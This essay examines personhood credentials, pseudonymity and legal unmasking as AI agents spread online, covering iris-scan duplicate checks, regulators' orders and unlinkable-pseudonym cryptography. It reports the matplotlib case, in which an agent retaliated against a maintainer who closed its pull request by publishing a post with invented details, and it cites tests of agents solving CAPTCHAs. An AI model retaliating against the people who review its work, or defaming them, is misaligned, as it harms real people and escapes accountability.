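# Pseudonymous personhood credentials and legal unmasking in a world of AI agents

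## Anonymity, humanity and responsibility online

A personhood credential is a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without naming them. Each issuer gives a person only one. Proponents want websites to use these credentials to limit fake accounts while letting users keep their pseudonyms. Legal unmasking means identifying the person behind a pseudonym through a court order or other legal demand. AI agents, programs that pursue tasks online with little supervision, have connected these two subjects because an agent can open accounts, publish text and damage someone's reputation while the person who runs it stays anonymous.

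### The matplotlib incident

In February 2026, an AI agent using the account name MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent was built on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, closed the request because the project's policy requires a human who can show that they understand any new code. The agent then looked up his past contributions and personal information and published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and included some invented details. Shambaugh gave his side in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) on his blog, The Shamblog, and added three more posts under the same title.

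At first nobody knew who ran the agent. In the second post of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh complained of "zero traceability" and estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side. He then examined the account's public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code, and reported in the third post that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack appearing eight hours in. This pattern is good evidence that software was operating the account, but it doesn't show whether someone had told the software to retaliate.

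The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The fourth post of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces the statement. The operator called the project a "social experiment", denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication, and described supervising the agent with replies of five to ten words. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. This account comes from an unidentified person, and Shambaugh acknowledged that the statement might be made up.

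In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* (2026), the Georgetown researcher Renée DiResta quotes Shambaugh's early view that finding the computer behind such an agent is "impossible". In March, however, he described a possible way to trace the operator in an interview with Weiss, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. Someone could subpoena GitHub for an email address, subpoena Google about the address, and continue from there, "and maybe you track them down". This process would be slow and uncertain. Shambaugh also told Weiss that he did not consider the post libellous. That would have left him with little to put before a judge, since courts generally want to see a plausible legal claim before they order a name disclosed.

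### Humanity, uniqueness and identity

Shambaugh could soon tell that MJ Rathbun was not human, because the agent's website described it as an AI, but he did not have the name of anyone responsible for it. Whether an account is run by a human and who is responsible for it are separate questions, and much of the confusion about online "verification" comes from treating them as one.

A website, app or agency (a "service") can ask whether a human is behind an account (humanity), whether it has already counted that human under another account (uniqueness), or which legal person the human is (identity). A ticket seller that limits each buyer to two seats needs to check uniqueness but doesn't need a name, while a bank opening an account needs the name. Even a name doesn't guarantee that the account holder is human, since the law also recognises companies as persons, as *Personhood credentials*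 (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), the paper that gave these credentials their name, notes.

Anonymity, pseudonymity and identification can then be defined fairly exactly. Under anonymity, a service does not learn who a visitor is and has no lasting handle by which to recognise them next time, although the visitor may still prove that they are human. Under pseudonymity, the service has a lasting handle but no legal name. An ordinary username is a pseudonym, but it does not establish uniqueness, since one person can register fifty of them. A pseudonym based on a one-per-person credential establishes both humanity and uniqueness without revealing identity. Identification supplies the legal name, and a service that keeps a list of names can usually use it to check uniqueness.

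Even when a service has reliably verified that a real person stands behind an account, it cannot infer from this who is typing. Adler and colleagues give the example of someone who verifies a dating profile with a genuine credential, then hands the profile to an AI agent to run a romance scam while remaining the person behind the account.

### Losing count and losing attribution

DiResta argues that AI agents are causing two distinct failures, one of which she calls Sybil collapse. In computer security, a Sybil attack is one actor posing as many people to gain influence or evade limits. DiResta argues that when one human can field a thousand convincing agents, every system that treats participants as countable individuals starts to break, including petitions, product reviews and public consultations. The US Federal Communications Commission faced an early version of this problem in 2017,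 when it invited comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. Adler and colleagues cite a figure of nearly 18 million bot-generated comments. The methods were crude compared with what AI now offers, so the weakness predates the technology, but a language model can make each fake comment different at almost no cost.

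The other failure is attribution collapse, in which an observer cannot tell whether an agent is impersonating someone, carrying out someone's instructions, or substituting its own judgment for a human's. The observer therefore does not know whom to hold responsible. DiResta's example is MJ Rathbun, and Shambaugh's attempt to reconstruct events supports her point. In The Shamblog's fourth post, he estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human had been posing as an agent. The difference between a careless operator and a malicious one would matter a great deal to a court, but Shambaugh had only the GitHub record and the operator's unverifiable statement to go on.

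Counting people and attributing acts need different remedies. To count people, a service needs to know that different humans are behind two accounts, but it doesn't need their names. To attribute an act, somebody has to be able to reach the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The designs compared here differ mainly on whether reaching the principal has to involve naming them.

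### Why the older checks no longer work

For some twenty years, services told people from programs mostly with CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as distorted letters that people could solve and programs could not. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agents on ten kinds of CAPTCHA in a simulated browser. Claude Opus 4.6, the best, solved 90% on average on uncluttered pages and all of the text puzzles. GPT-5.4 averaged 70%, and the weakest model under 10%. Scores fell on cluttered pages, and fell again when the test also required clicks and drags consistent with solving the puzzle. Song and colleagues conclude that agents are still brittle at this task, which was fair for the models they tested, though stronger ones have come out since. Even a puzzle that defeated every model would not keep bots out because, as Adler and colleagues point out, a script can pay a human worker a fraction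 of a cent to solve it.

Phone numbers fail because they show at best that someone controls a line, and virtual numbers are too easy to get for one number to mean one person. Uploaded documents reveal more than the service needs. A selfie with a driving licence discloses a name, an address and a birth date, when the service only needed evidence that the user is human. Such pictures are also weak proof, because AI tools can now fake them and fraudsters can buy photographs of real people holding up their passports.

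### What a personhood credential promises

Adler and 31 colleagues from OpenAI, Microsoft, and several universities and non-profit groups published their proposal in August 2024. DiResta was a co-author, so her later endorsement of the idea is not an outsider's. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded the company behind World, which scans people's irises to establish that each is a distinct human, so the paper's setting is not quite neutral either. Adler and colleagues disclose the connection and endorse no particular system.

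In the 1980s, cryptographers proposed anonymous credentials, which let a holder prove one statement about themselves and reveal nothing else. The phrase "proof of personhood" later came from blockchain communities that wanted to hand out votes or currency per human and had to stop people from claiming several shares. The 2024 paper applied this work to AI-driven deception across the internet, and does not present the idea as new. The market has since moved towards agents too. In *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, Singal (2026) reported in October that World had launched proof-of-human tools for them.

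At enrolment, an issuer, such as a government or private body, confirms that the applicant is a real person to whom it has not already given a credential. The holder can then prove to any participating service that they have a valid credential without showing the credential itself. They usually do this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Adler and colleagues set two requirements for such a system.

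- One credential per person per issuer. The issuer must have an effective check for people who have enrolled before. It must also make credentials expire, or re-check their holders periodically, to limit the use of stolen and transferred ones.
- Unlinkable pseudonyms. Each service sees a stable identifier for the holder that differs from the one every other service sees. The issuer and the services cannot connect these identifiers through the credential, even if they pool their records.

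Each issuer gives a person only one credential, but someone who enrols with four issuers holds four, and can open four accounts on a forum that accepts them all and allows one account per credential. Adler and colleagues want multiple issuers because a single one would hold too much power over who may take part online. The credentials therefore limit how many accounts a person can have but do not give an exact headcount. Four accounts instead of forty thousand is a huge improvement for a social network, but might not be good enough in a close vote.

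The scheme also depends on AI's inability, as of 2024, to pass as a person offline or break advanced cryptography. If AI gained either ability, the case for the credentials would need to be reexamined.

Adler and colleagues suggest that a principal could attach their credential to an AI agent to show that a real person stands behind it. If the agent did harm and the principal failed to put things right, the service could suspend the credential, and the principal would lose the ability to vouch for other agents there. The service could impose this penalty without learning the principal's name, but it would do little for the injured party. In a footnote, Adler and colleagues concede that most legal theories of liability for agents assume a victim who can sue the principal. That requires an identifiable principal, "which a PHC alone does not achieve" (PHC is their abbreviation for the credential).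 If GitHub had required personhood credentials in February 2026, it could have barred MJ Rathbun's operator from coming back with a new agent, but Shambaugh would still not have known whom to sue.

### Four arrangements

A service can treat the people and agents that use it in four broad ways, each with a trade-off.

The first option is to have no credential, as on most of the internet today. There is then no reliable way to count people, and attribution depends on whatever traces an account leaves. Those traces can be extensive, and a subpoena may still reveal who is behind an account that has no credential.

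A service can instead require the kind of credential Adler and colleagues describe, which nobody can trace to a name. A victim can still get an abuser suspended, but cannot use the credential to find out whom to sue, even with a court order. The holder's browser and network connection may still identify them, because the credential does not hide that information.

Under the third arrangement, the credential hides the user's name from services in ordinary use, but the name can be recovered through legal process. Honest users can therefore no longer be certain of remaining pseudonymous, because that depends on the good behaviour of whoever controls recovery and of the courts and governments that can command them. The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 definition. Adler and colleagues write at one point of unlinkability "by default", which might allow exceptions, but they also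 hold that a fully private credential must withstand a government that compels services to turn over their records. And recovery helps only people who can meet the legal test for it, which Shambaugh, going by his own assessment of the post, might not have met.

Finally, a service can require real names. This rules out all pseudonymous speech, including that of activists under authoritarian governments. DiResta has such activists in mind when she calls identification unnecessary in some cases and dangerous in others. Requiring real names also does not guarantee attribution, since the name on an account may belong to a straw principal, a real person whose identity is used for an account that someone else controls.

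Different parts of the internet can have different requirements. DiResta would require strong proof of identity or attributes in banking, law and health, proof of humanity alone in some other places, and no check on much of the web. The public seems to hold similar views. In a survey she conducted with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown research group, over three-quarters of those asked were willing to use a credential for finance or health care, but only about a quarter would do so on social media, where much sockpuppet activity takes place.

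## How an issuer checks that a person is real and new

At enrolment, an attendant or a good camera can usually confirm that the applicant is a living human. Catching a repeat applicant is harder because the issuer must compare each applicant with everyone already enrolled, which nearly always requires keeping some data about them. Much of the trouble that World, the iris-scanning project, has had with regulators concerns the data it keeps.

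Adler and colleagues leave the basis of the check to the issuer. They name government IDs, social ties and body measurements as possibilities.

### World's iris scan

An applicant for a World ID installs World's app and looks into the Orb, a purpose-built camera that photographs the eyes and face. World does not ask for a name or an email address. The Orb checks that the applicant is a living person and not a picture, then turns each iris image into an iris code, a string of 12,800 bits.

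To make the code, software runs small wave-shaped filters over the texture of the iris. At each point it records which quarter of the wave's cycle the response falls in and ignores how strong the response is. WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of a chapter of World's white paper, explains that strength varies with lighting and focus, while position in the cycle mostly does not. A second string of bits, the mask, marks where something such as an eyelash has spoiled the image.

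To compare two codes, the software takes the bits that both masks leave usable, counts how many differ, and divides by the number of usable bits. Codes from unrelated eyes differ in about half their bits, as two series of coin tosses would. Codes from the same eye differ in far fewer, so the software treats any result below a set threshold as a match. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that also tries each new code at 31 slightly different rotations and checks both eyes, which makes it less likely to miss a repeat applicant. With 18 million people enrolled, checking one newcomer takes about 1.1 billion comparisons.

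World has changed what it stores twice. From its launch in July 2023 until May 2024, it kept iris codes as plain text in a database. It then moved to secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. The Orb splits each number in the code into random-looking shares that add up to the original, and sends the shares to different parties. A single share doesn't reveal the number, but the parties can still calculate together whether two codes match. Bloemen and colleagues made this fast enough for daily use. They rearranged the distance formula, which cut the data the parties must exchange for a database of a million codes from about 3 gigabytes to 2 megabytes.

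The Worldcoin Foundation, which was then responsible for the data, advertised "perfect information-theoretic security". That is a fair description of a single share, but the protocol assumes that most of the parties are honest, and parties that pooled enough shares could rebuild the codes. In 2024 the parties included the Foundation's German subsidiary and Tools for Humanity, the company that develops the Orb. They were kept from rebuilding the codes mainly by a contract that penalized merging shares.

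The present system dates from May 2025 and meets part of this objection. According to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*, the engineering company Nethermind and three universities (Erlangen-Nuremberg, Berkeley and KAIST in Korea) operate it, and neither the Foundation nor Tools for Humanity runs a node. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) reports that the parties also no longer see the distances between codes. By the company's account, the Orb encrypts the user's images and codes, sends them to the user's phone and deletes its own copy. World describes the data left with the operators as anonymous. But the operators must still hold data that can be matched when the same eyes are scanned again, or the duplicate check would not work, and regulators have repeatedly raised this point.

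An applicant can beat the check by fooling the camera with a false eye, or by presenting an eye that no longer matches its stored iris code. According to Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, alcohol dilates the pupil and may cause iris scanners to reject people they should recognise. That error would keep someone out at a door, but in a duplicate check it lets them enrol again, because the system counts anyone it fails to recognise as new. Someone can also skip the Orb and buy a World ID from a person who has already been scanned.

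In April 2026 Tiago Sada, the chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, said that 18 million people had scanned their irises and had used their credentials 150 million times, Biometric Update reported. In November 2024, 7 million people had scanned their irises. The project reported 15 million users at the time, but that number included people who had only installed the app.

### The arithmetic of the duplicate check

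Let *f* be the false match rate, the chance that the codes of two different people match by accident. A newcomer gets in only by escaping an accidental match with every one of the *N* people already enrolled. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of escaping them all is (1−*f*)^*N*, so the system wrongly refuses a genuine newcomer with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*,

which is close to *N* times *f* as long as that product is small. A false match rate of one in a billion (10^-9) sounds negligible. With 18 million people enrolled, though, it means turning away about 1.8% of genuine newcomers, or one in 56. At 10^-12 the share falls to about 0.002%.

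An issuer that enrolls *N* users will wrongly refuse roughly *N*²*f*/2 people along the way. For 18 million users, that is about 161,000 people if *f* is 10^-9 and about 160 if it is 10^-12. Because the total grows with the square of *N*, ten times as many users means about a hundred times as many wrongful refusals.

World's white paper gives error rates for a single eye under three sets of assumptions. The first comes from John Daugman, the Cambridge computer scientist who invented iris codes, the second from a leading commercial algorithm by the Japanese company NEC, and the third is World's own cautious early guess about scanning outdoors. The paper then compares refusing an applicant if either eye matches someone already enrolled, which roughly doubles the single-eye rate *f*, with refusing only if both eyes match the same person, which squares it. The table applies these rates to 18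 million enrolled people and assumes that errors in the two eyes are independent.

| Source of the rates | False match rate, one eye | Newcomers refused if either eye matches | Newcomers refused only if both eyes match | Repeat applicants missed if both eyes must match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daugman | 1.1 × 10^-7 | 98% | 1 in 4.6 million | 0.03% |
| NEC | 10^-8 | 30% | 1 in 560 million | 8.8% |
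| World's early guess | 10^-6 | practically all | 1 in 56,000 | 1.0% |

The either-eye rule is plainly unusable at this size, and according to the white paper it breaks down after a few million users. World therefore requires both eyes to match. This makes repeat applicants harder to catch, as the last column shows, because they now get through if the system fails to recognise just one of their eyes. That risk does not grow with the database, since only a repeat applicant's own earlier record can expose them, but a person can come back and try again.

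When it was written, the white paper put World's own algorithm close to Daugman's figures, which would mean missing about one repeat applicant in 3,600. There are reasons to treat this as a best case. Squaring the rate assumes that the two eyes are independent, which is too generous if whatever makes two people's left eyes look alike also affects their right eyes. The public results for World's open-source matcher, in its *IRIS PERFORMANCE CARD*, come from test images dating from 2005, so they are not much of a guide to how the Orb performs in a shopping centre.

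An operator can lower *f* by demanding a closer match. Daugman argues in *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* that tiny adjustments to the threshold are enough for a country-sized database. His *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* (2005) provides strong evidence. It compared every possible pair among 632,500 iris images from a border-crossing programme in the Middle East and found a false match rate below one in 200 billion at reasonable thresholds. At that rate, even a single-eye check would refuse fewer than one newcomer in 10,000 at World's present size.

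A stricter threshold should let more repeat applicants through. In May 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, published results for a two-eye algorithm searching a database of 500,000 people. When the operator accepted false alarms on 1% of searches for people not in the database, the algorithm missed 0.51% of the people who were in it. Cutting false alarms tenfold raised the miss rate only to 0.61%, so Daugman is right that a stricter threshold adds few misses. But a miss rate of half a percent is some eighteen times the rate that World's white paper implies for its own system. NIST's images came from ordinary operational use and not from an Orb, so part of the gap may reflect a better camera in the Orb. Even at the higher miss rate, the system would catch about 199 of every 200 repeat applicants on a given attempt, which is enough to stop one person from easily collecting a hundred World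 IDs.

### What regulators ordered

The Bavarian data protection authority, BayLDA, investigated World for the European Union, because the Foundation's only European subsidiary was in Bavaria. BayLDA's *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024) announced the outcome on 19 December 2024. The full text, from the Bavaria Data Protection Authority for the Private Sector (2025), reprimands the Foundation for keeping iris codes as plain text for almost ten months. It orders the Foundation to

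- erase the codes and shares it had gathered through its European operations up to 13 December 2024,
- obtain explicit consent before storing iris data and comparing newcomers against it, and
- give users a way to have their data erased.

The Foundation must stop running the comparisons in Europe until it has put consent and erasure in place. Ignoring every order would cost it €440,000 in penalty payments, and the authority could still impose a separate fine. The deadlines start only when the decision becomes final, and the company told BayLDA that it would appeal.

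According to the decision, the Foundation replied that it had voluntarily erased the old codes in May 2024, when it switched to shares. It argued that iris codes are not personal data, because it attaches no name to them, nor legally biometric data, because it uses them to establish that someone is a person, not which person. It called the feared large-scale theft of codes unrealistic and said that a system based on consent would "fatally defeat the purpose" of World ID.

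An issuer cannot fully enforce a one-per-person rule if users have an unconditional right to erasure. Users can withdraw consent, and a person whose record has been erased looks new the next time they enrol. The issuer could cancel the old credential when it erases the record, so that nobody ever holds two. But the person could still return with new pseudonyms that aren't linked to any earlier suspension, and keeping suspended users out is much of the reason Adler and colleagues want the credentials. BayLDA's president, Michael Will, gave priority to the right to erasure and said that all users who had provided iris data would be able to enforce it.

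In January 2026 Tools for Humanity told Spain's data protection agency that it would reopen in Barcelona the following month with the 2025 system. The company said that it now had sole responsibility for Spanish users' data and that the new system "anonymizes data once it leaves the Orb". The AEPD (2026) replied in February with a formal warning that the plans might breach European data protection law. It reasoned that a code made from someone's iris and used to check that they are unique looks very much like biometric data as the law defines it. It also doubted that users fully control data they can reach only through the company's app. The company's risk assessment had not settled whether the scan was necessary and proportionate, which includes considering alternatives without biometrics. Its privacy notices did not explain the legal basis for processing biometric data.

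The AEPD stressed that it was acting on a possibility, and a warning of this kind is neither a fine nor a finding that anyone broke the law. The warning still had an effect. MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026) reported on 16 February that the reopening had been postponed.

Kenya's case was about how World recruited people. According to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, World gave each person who enrolled tokens worth about 7,000 shillings ($50) and registered more than 350,000 Kenyans within a week of its launch. On 5 May 2025, in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others*, the High Court of Kenya held that the data collection was unlawful. Justice Aburili found that the World companies had started without valid registration or a proper impact assessment, had continued after the data protection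 commissioner told them to restrict processing, and had sent data abroad without showing that they met the legal conditions. Because of the tokens, she did not accept that people had consented freely, and she noted that Orb operators had often installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf. She gave the companies seven days to destroy the data under the commissioner's supervision.

The companies had argued in court that the organisations suing them lacked standing and should have gone to the commissioner first. The companies also said they had submitted an impact assessment. The Katiba Institute, which led the case, has since welcomed the deletion of the data. In October 2025 the Philippine privacy commission also ordered Tools for Humanity to stop processing data, and World said it would appeal, Biometric Update reported.

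World also promised, in the January letter to Spain, a trial in which users would get subscriptions and local services instead of tokens. This would remove the cash-like payment, but someone might still enrol mainly for the reward.

### Government documents

A government that issues personhood credentials can use a registry it already has. Adler and colleagues suggest issuing one to everyone with a tax identification number, or building on digital driving licences. The applicant proves that they are the person in a record, and the agency marks that record as used. This catches duplicates without a new biometric database, and the check is as reliable as the registry. The agency knows the name of everyone it has enrolled, but the system can be designed so that it cannot tell how they later use the credential.

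Checking is harder for a private issuer. It can ask applicants to hold a modern passport against their phone, then read the passport's chip and check the issuing state's digital signature, which is far harder to forge than a photograph of the document. To catch duplicates, it also needs a record of the passports it has accepted. It can store scrambled passport numbers instead of the originals, but ordinary scrambling is weak protection because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values and a computer can try them all. The scrambling therefore also needs a secret key, which the issuer must guard.

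An issuer that allows one credential per identity document can still give one person several, because a dual citizen has two passports and a renewed passport usually has a new number. A thief can enrol with someone else's document unless the issuer also compares the applicant's face with the photograph, and a corrupt official can create a record for a person who does not exist. A government could do the same on a large scale, and a foreign website could not detect it. People without documents cannot enrol at all.

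### Vouching and gatherings

BrightID, an open-source project, relies on social connections rather than documents or body scans. Users connect with people they know through an app, and each connection counts as a small endorsement. Software analyses the pattern of these connections to find duplicate accounts. Someone who creates a thousand fake accounts can have them all endorse one another, but those accounts will have few links to anybody else. If trust spreads outwards from a core of accounts known to be genuine, and only three links lead into the fake cluster, the thousand accounts have to share the trust that comes through those links, and each ends up with almost none.

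Checking people through their connections and endorsements works well against large clusters of fake accounts but often misses small-scale cheating. A person with one account among colleagues and another among relatives looks like two well-connected people. Some people will endorse a false account as a favour or for money. Endorsements made over video calls are becoming less reliable because AI can now simulate a convincing person. The operator holds no biometrics but needs a map of who knows whom, which can be as revealing as a list of names. People without friends on the network may struggle to join.

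Gatherings are the only basis for checking people that needs no lasting record of them. The computer scientist Bryan Ford has long promoted "pseudonym parties", where everyone who wants a credential goes to one of many meeting places at the same hour. The organisers close the doors at every site, then hand each person one token on the way out. Because nobody can be in two places at once, this rules out duplicates without attendees needing to show a document, give a name or be matched against a record.

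The token shows only that its holder was one person on that day, so it has to expire and people have to keep attending. That is hard for shift workers, carers and anyone who is ill or lives far from a venue. The weak point is the organisers, who could keep spare tokens for themselves or report a crowded meeting that never took place. Outsiders can guard against this by sending observers or filming the room, but filming reduces the anonymity that makes the method attractive.

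### Why a genuine device is not a person

Many phones, laptops and security keys contain a chip with a secret key installed by the manufacturer. In device attestation, a service asks the chip to sign a statement that the device is a genuine model and, on many phones, that its software is unmodified. The service then checks the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate. This takes no effort from the user and defeats a bot that merely pretends to be a phone.

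Software can operate a genuine phone, so a phone's attestation that it is genuine does not prove that a person is using it. A person can connect a rack of real handsets to a computer that taps and types on all of them, and every handset will still pass attestation. Requiring a fingerprint unlock does not solve this, because the phone compares the finger with the one its owner registered on that same phone, and the owner can approve an action and leave the rest to a program.

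Attestation does not prove uniqueness either. Someone with ten phones can get ten valid attestations, while a family sharing one phone can get only one. Some manufacturers give the same attestation key to a large batch of devices so that websites cannot use it to track anyone, which also prevents a service from counting devices. Adler and colleagues list hardware identifiers among the defences that often fall short. Attestation still makes each fake account cost about as much as a cheap phone, and it can help protect a credential that an issuer has granted on other grounds.

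### Humanity Protocol's nine million IDs

A large number of IDs is not evidence that anyone checked them. Humanity Protocol, a Hong Kong-based rival of World, planned to scan users' palms to check that each was a unique person, but it let them create a "Human ID" first by linking a cryptocurrency wallet and social media accounts. Biometric Update reported that it had signed up more than a million people by November 2024, while palm capture by phone was still planned for a later phase of testing. The project had promised to give away 1.2 billion tokens, some to verified users, which gave people a financial reason to create IDs in bulk.

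In a conversation leaked in June 2025, Humanity Protocol's founder, Terence Kwok, said that "quite a lot" of the project's nine million Human IDs were bots and that the number of verified people was approaching a million. DL News' *Humanity Protocol token plummets* published the remarks while the project's website was advertising more than six million Human IDs under the slogan "growing one human at a time". Kwok confirmed in a statement that just under a million users were verifiably human and that not all the others had completed a biometric or social check. DL News first reported that 88% of users were bots, but issued a correction because an unverified user may well be a person who never did the scan. Nobody outside the company can say how many of the other eight million are bots.

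When the company dropped proof of personhood early in 2026 in favour of credentials about age, income and the like, it still cited the large figure of more than eight million Human IDs, according to Biometric Update's *Humanity Protocol pivots from Proof-of-Personhood but sticks with palm biometrics*. After thieves obtained its private keys in June and took about $36 million, Kwok gave a more careful count in an interview for The Block's *Humanity Protocol repositions toward enterprise AI after $36 million hack, founder says* (2026). He said there were around 10 million sign-ups, of whom "a couple of million" held completed credentials. A service that accepts a Human ID as proof of a person therefore needs to find out whether the holder finished the check.

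## How one credential produces separate pseudonyms

Once an issuer has decided that an applicant is real and new, it has to give them a credential that works at many websites without making them recognisable from one to the next. If the credential were a certificate with a serial number, any two services could recognise the holder by comparing serial numbers. Adler and colleagues sketch a solution in an appendix. The holder keeps a secret number, and their software uses it to calculate a different pseudonym for each service. The service can check the calculation without learning the secret. Cryptographers first used the idea in electronic cash, to catch anyone who spent the same digital coin twice.

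### The secret, the commitment and the proof

At enrolment, the holder's phone picks a long random number *s* and keeps it. It then picks a second random number *r* and sends the issuer a commitment to *s*:

*C* = Com(*s*, *r*)

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The issuer cannot work out *s* from the commitment *C* (a property called hiding), and the holder cannot later claim that *C* contained a different number (a property called binding). After the duplicate check, the issuer either signs *C* or adds it to a public list of valid commitments. Adler and colleagues describe the list version, with public keys in place of commitments.

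The issuer must make sure that each person it has checked gets only one *C*. *BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes how a person could get two by opening two enrolment sessions at once. Each session compares the person with a database that does not yet contain them, so neither finds a match. The *BioBind* design prevents this by rejecting a session if the database has changed since the comparison.

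When the holder visits service *A*, their phone calculates the pseudonym

*P* = *F*(*s*, *A*)

where *A* is a label for the service, such as its web address, and *F* is a keyed pseudorandom function. With the same key *s* and the same label, *F* always gives the same result. To anyone without the key, the results look random. More exactly, an efficient program that may choose labels and see the results cannot distinguish *F* from a table of random values noticeably better than by guessing. Two services therefore cannot tell whether their pseudonyms belong to one person or two. Designers often build *F* from a hash function, which scrambles its input irreversibly. The secret has to be long and random because an attacker could otherwise try every possibility, as they could if *s* were a passport number.

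The holder could still invent an *s* that no issuer has approved, so they also send a zero-knowledge proof of this statement:

"I know *s*, *r* and *C* such that *C* = Com(*s*, *r*), the issuer has signed or listed *C*, and *P* = *F*(*s*, *A*)."

The service sees *P*, *A* and the issuer's public key or list, but none of the other values. The proof is sound, meaning a cheat has a negligible chance of proving a false statement. It includes a random number that the service has just chosen, so nobody can record a proof and replay it later. With a public list, the issuer usually arranges the commitments in a tree of hashes and publishes the value at the top. The holder proves that a path leads from their entry to the top without revealing which entry is theirs. For a list of 18 million people, that path takes 25 hashing steps.

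### Two services and a second attempt

Suppose Lena enrols with an issuer and then joins a forum. Her phone calculates *F*(*s*, forum), a long string beginning 7f3a, and the forum opens an account under it. The next day she buys concert tickets, and the ticket seller sees a string beginning c09e. If the two companies compare databases, they find no value in common. The issuer may know Lena's legal name and her commitment, but it cannot calculate either string without *s*.

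An issuer that chose *s* for her could calculate her pseudonym at every service. BioBind's enrolment station therefore receives only a hash of *s*. The basic protocol has no way to trace a pseudonym to a name, but some designers add one.

A week later, Lena tries to open a second forum account with a new email address and a different browser. Her phone calculates 7f3a again, and the forum rejects the account because that value is already in its table. If she sends an invented value, she cannot produce a valid proof, because the secret inside her commitment gives only one correct result for the forum. She would need a second commitment, which would mean passing the issuer's duplicate check again.

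Lena's software must take the label from the address of the site she is visiting. If it accepted any label a site sent, the ticket seller could ask for her pseudonym under the forum's label, receive 7f3a, and match her two accounts. A company that owns both sites could use one label for both, and the protocol would then treat them as a single service. Separate pseudonyms also don't hide her network address or her browser's characteristics.

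### Bans and account limits

The forum bans Lena by putting her pseudonym, 7f3a, on a blocklist. She gets the same pseudonym every time she returns, so the ban holds without the forum learning who she is.

A forum that allows *k* accounts per person can enforce the limit in two ways. It can count the accounts opened under one pseudonym and stop at *k*, but then it knows which accounts belong together. Or it can have the holder add a counter *i* to the calculation, *F*(*s*, *A*, *i*), and prove that *i* lies between 1 and *k*. This gives each holder *k* pseudonyms that even the forum cannot connect, an option Adler and colleagues mention. But banning one pseudonym leaves the person with *k* − 1 others. A forum must therefore choose between letting people keep separate personas and being able to ban the whole person.

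Adding a time period instead of a counter gives each person, for example, one pseudonym per month, which suits a monthly quota. Bans then lapse at the end of the month unless the forum can also block a permanent pseudonym.

Leaving out the service's label gives a person the same value at every site during a given time period. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, finds this problem in MoLE, a draft protocol for anonymous credentials in web browsers, which derives the value from only the credential and the time period. Either sites can use the value to recognise the person across the web, or the person can use only one site per period.

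### Expiry, loss and recovery

Credentials have to expire or be rechecked, and a user's pseudonyms persist only if the secret *s* stays the same. If the issuer renews its signature on the old commitment, Lena keeps her accounts and the forum's bans still apply. If she enrols again with a new secret, she loses her accounts and the forum's existing bans no longer work against her.

Losing the phone is worse, because without a backup of *s*, neither Lena nor the issuer can recalculate her pseudonyms. When she asks for a replacement, the duplicate check shows that she has already enrolled, so the issuer should first cancel her old credential, which requires a record of which commitment was hers. Adler and colleagues point out that an issuer can avoid keeping this record by noting only that someone has used a particular ID number, and not which credential they received. That is more private, but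 the issuer then cannot tell which credential to cancel. They suggest backup codes, hardware tokens and short expiry periods, and note that someone waiting for a replacement could use a credential from another issuer.

Nobody can match a commitment to a pseudonym without *s*, so a record linking Lena's name to her commitment does not by itself expose her pseudonyms. The larger weakness is that a banned user can report a lost phone, get a replacement credential with a new secret, and return under a new pseudonym. The issuer cannot carry the ban over because it does not know about it. Limiting replacements, for instance to one a year, would at least slow this down. Backups also carry a risk, because a thief who copies *s* can recalculate Lena's pseudonym at any service and connect accounts she opened years ago.

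Pseudonyms can also help people who are locked out of an account at an ordinary website. Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat (2025), in *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials*, suggest that these people could use a digital wallet to get back in, so websites wouldn't have to run their own recovery procedures.

### The case for bounded credentials

If a service accepts *m* issuers and allows *k* accounts per credential, one person can hold at most

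*m* × *k*

accounts there. With four issuers and three accounts each, the maximum is twelve. If the service sets a different limit for each issuer, the maximum is the sum of the limits.

Adler and colleagues defend this arrangement, which they call bounded credentials, by comparing it with two extremes. If people could get unlimited credentials, issuers would have little power and would need to store almost nothing about them, but a banned user could get another credential. If a single issuer gave each person only one credential, services could count each person only once. But anyone who objected to that issuer's methods would have to accept them or go without a credential, and anyone who lost their credential would be shut out everywhere. Allowing a few credentials per person gives people some choice of issuer and still makes large-scale deception hard.

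The bound stops mass spam but is less effective against a determined harasser, who can start over with each new issuer. It protects online polls least, because most people will get only one credential and open one account, while a manipulator will get every available credential and open every account allowed. In the example above, the manipulator would have twelve times the influence of an ordinary participant.

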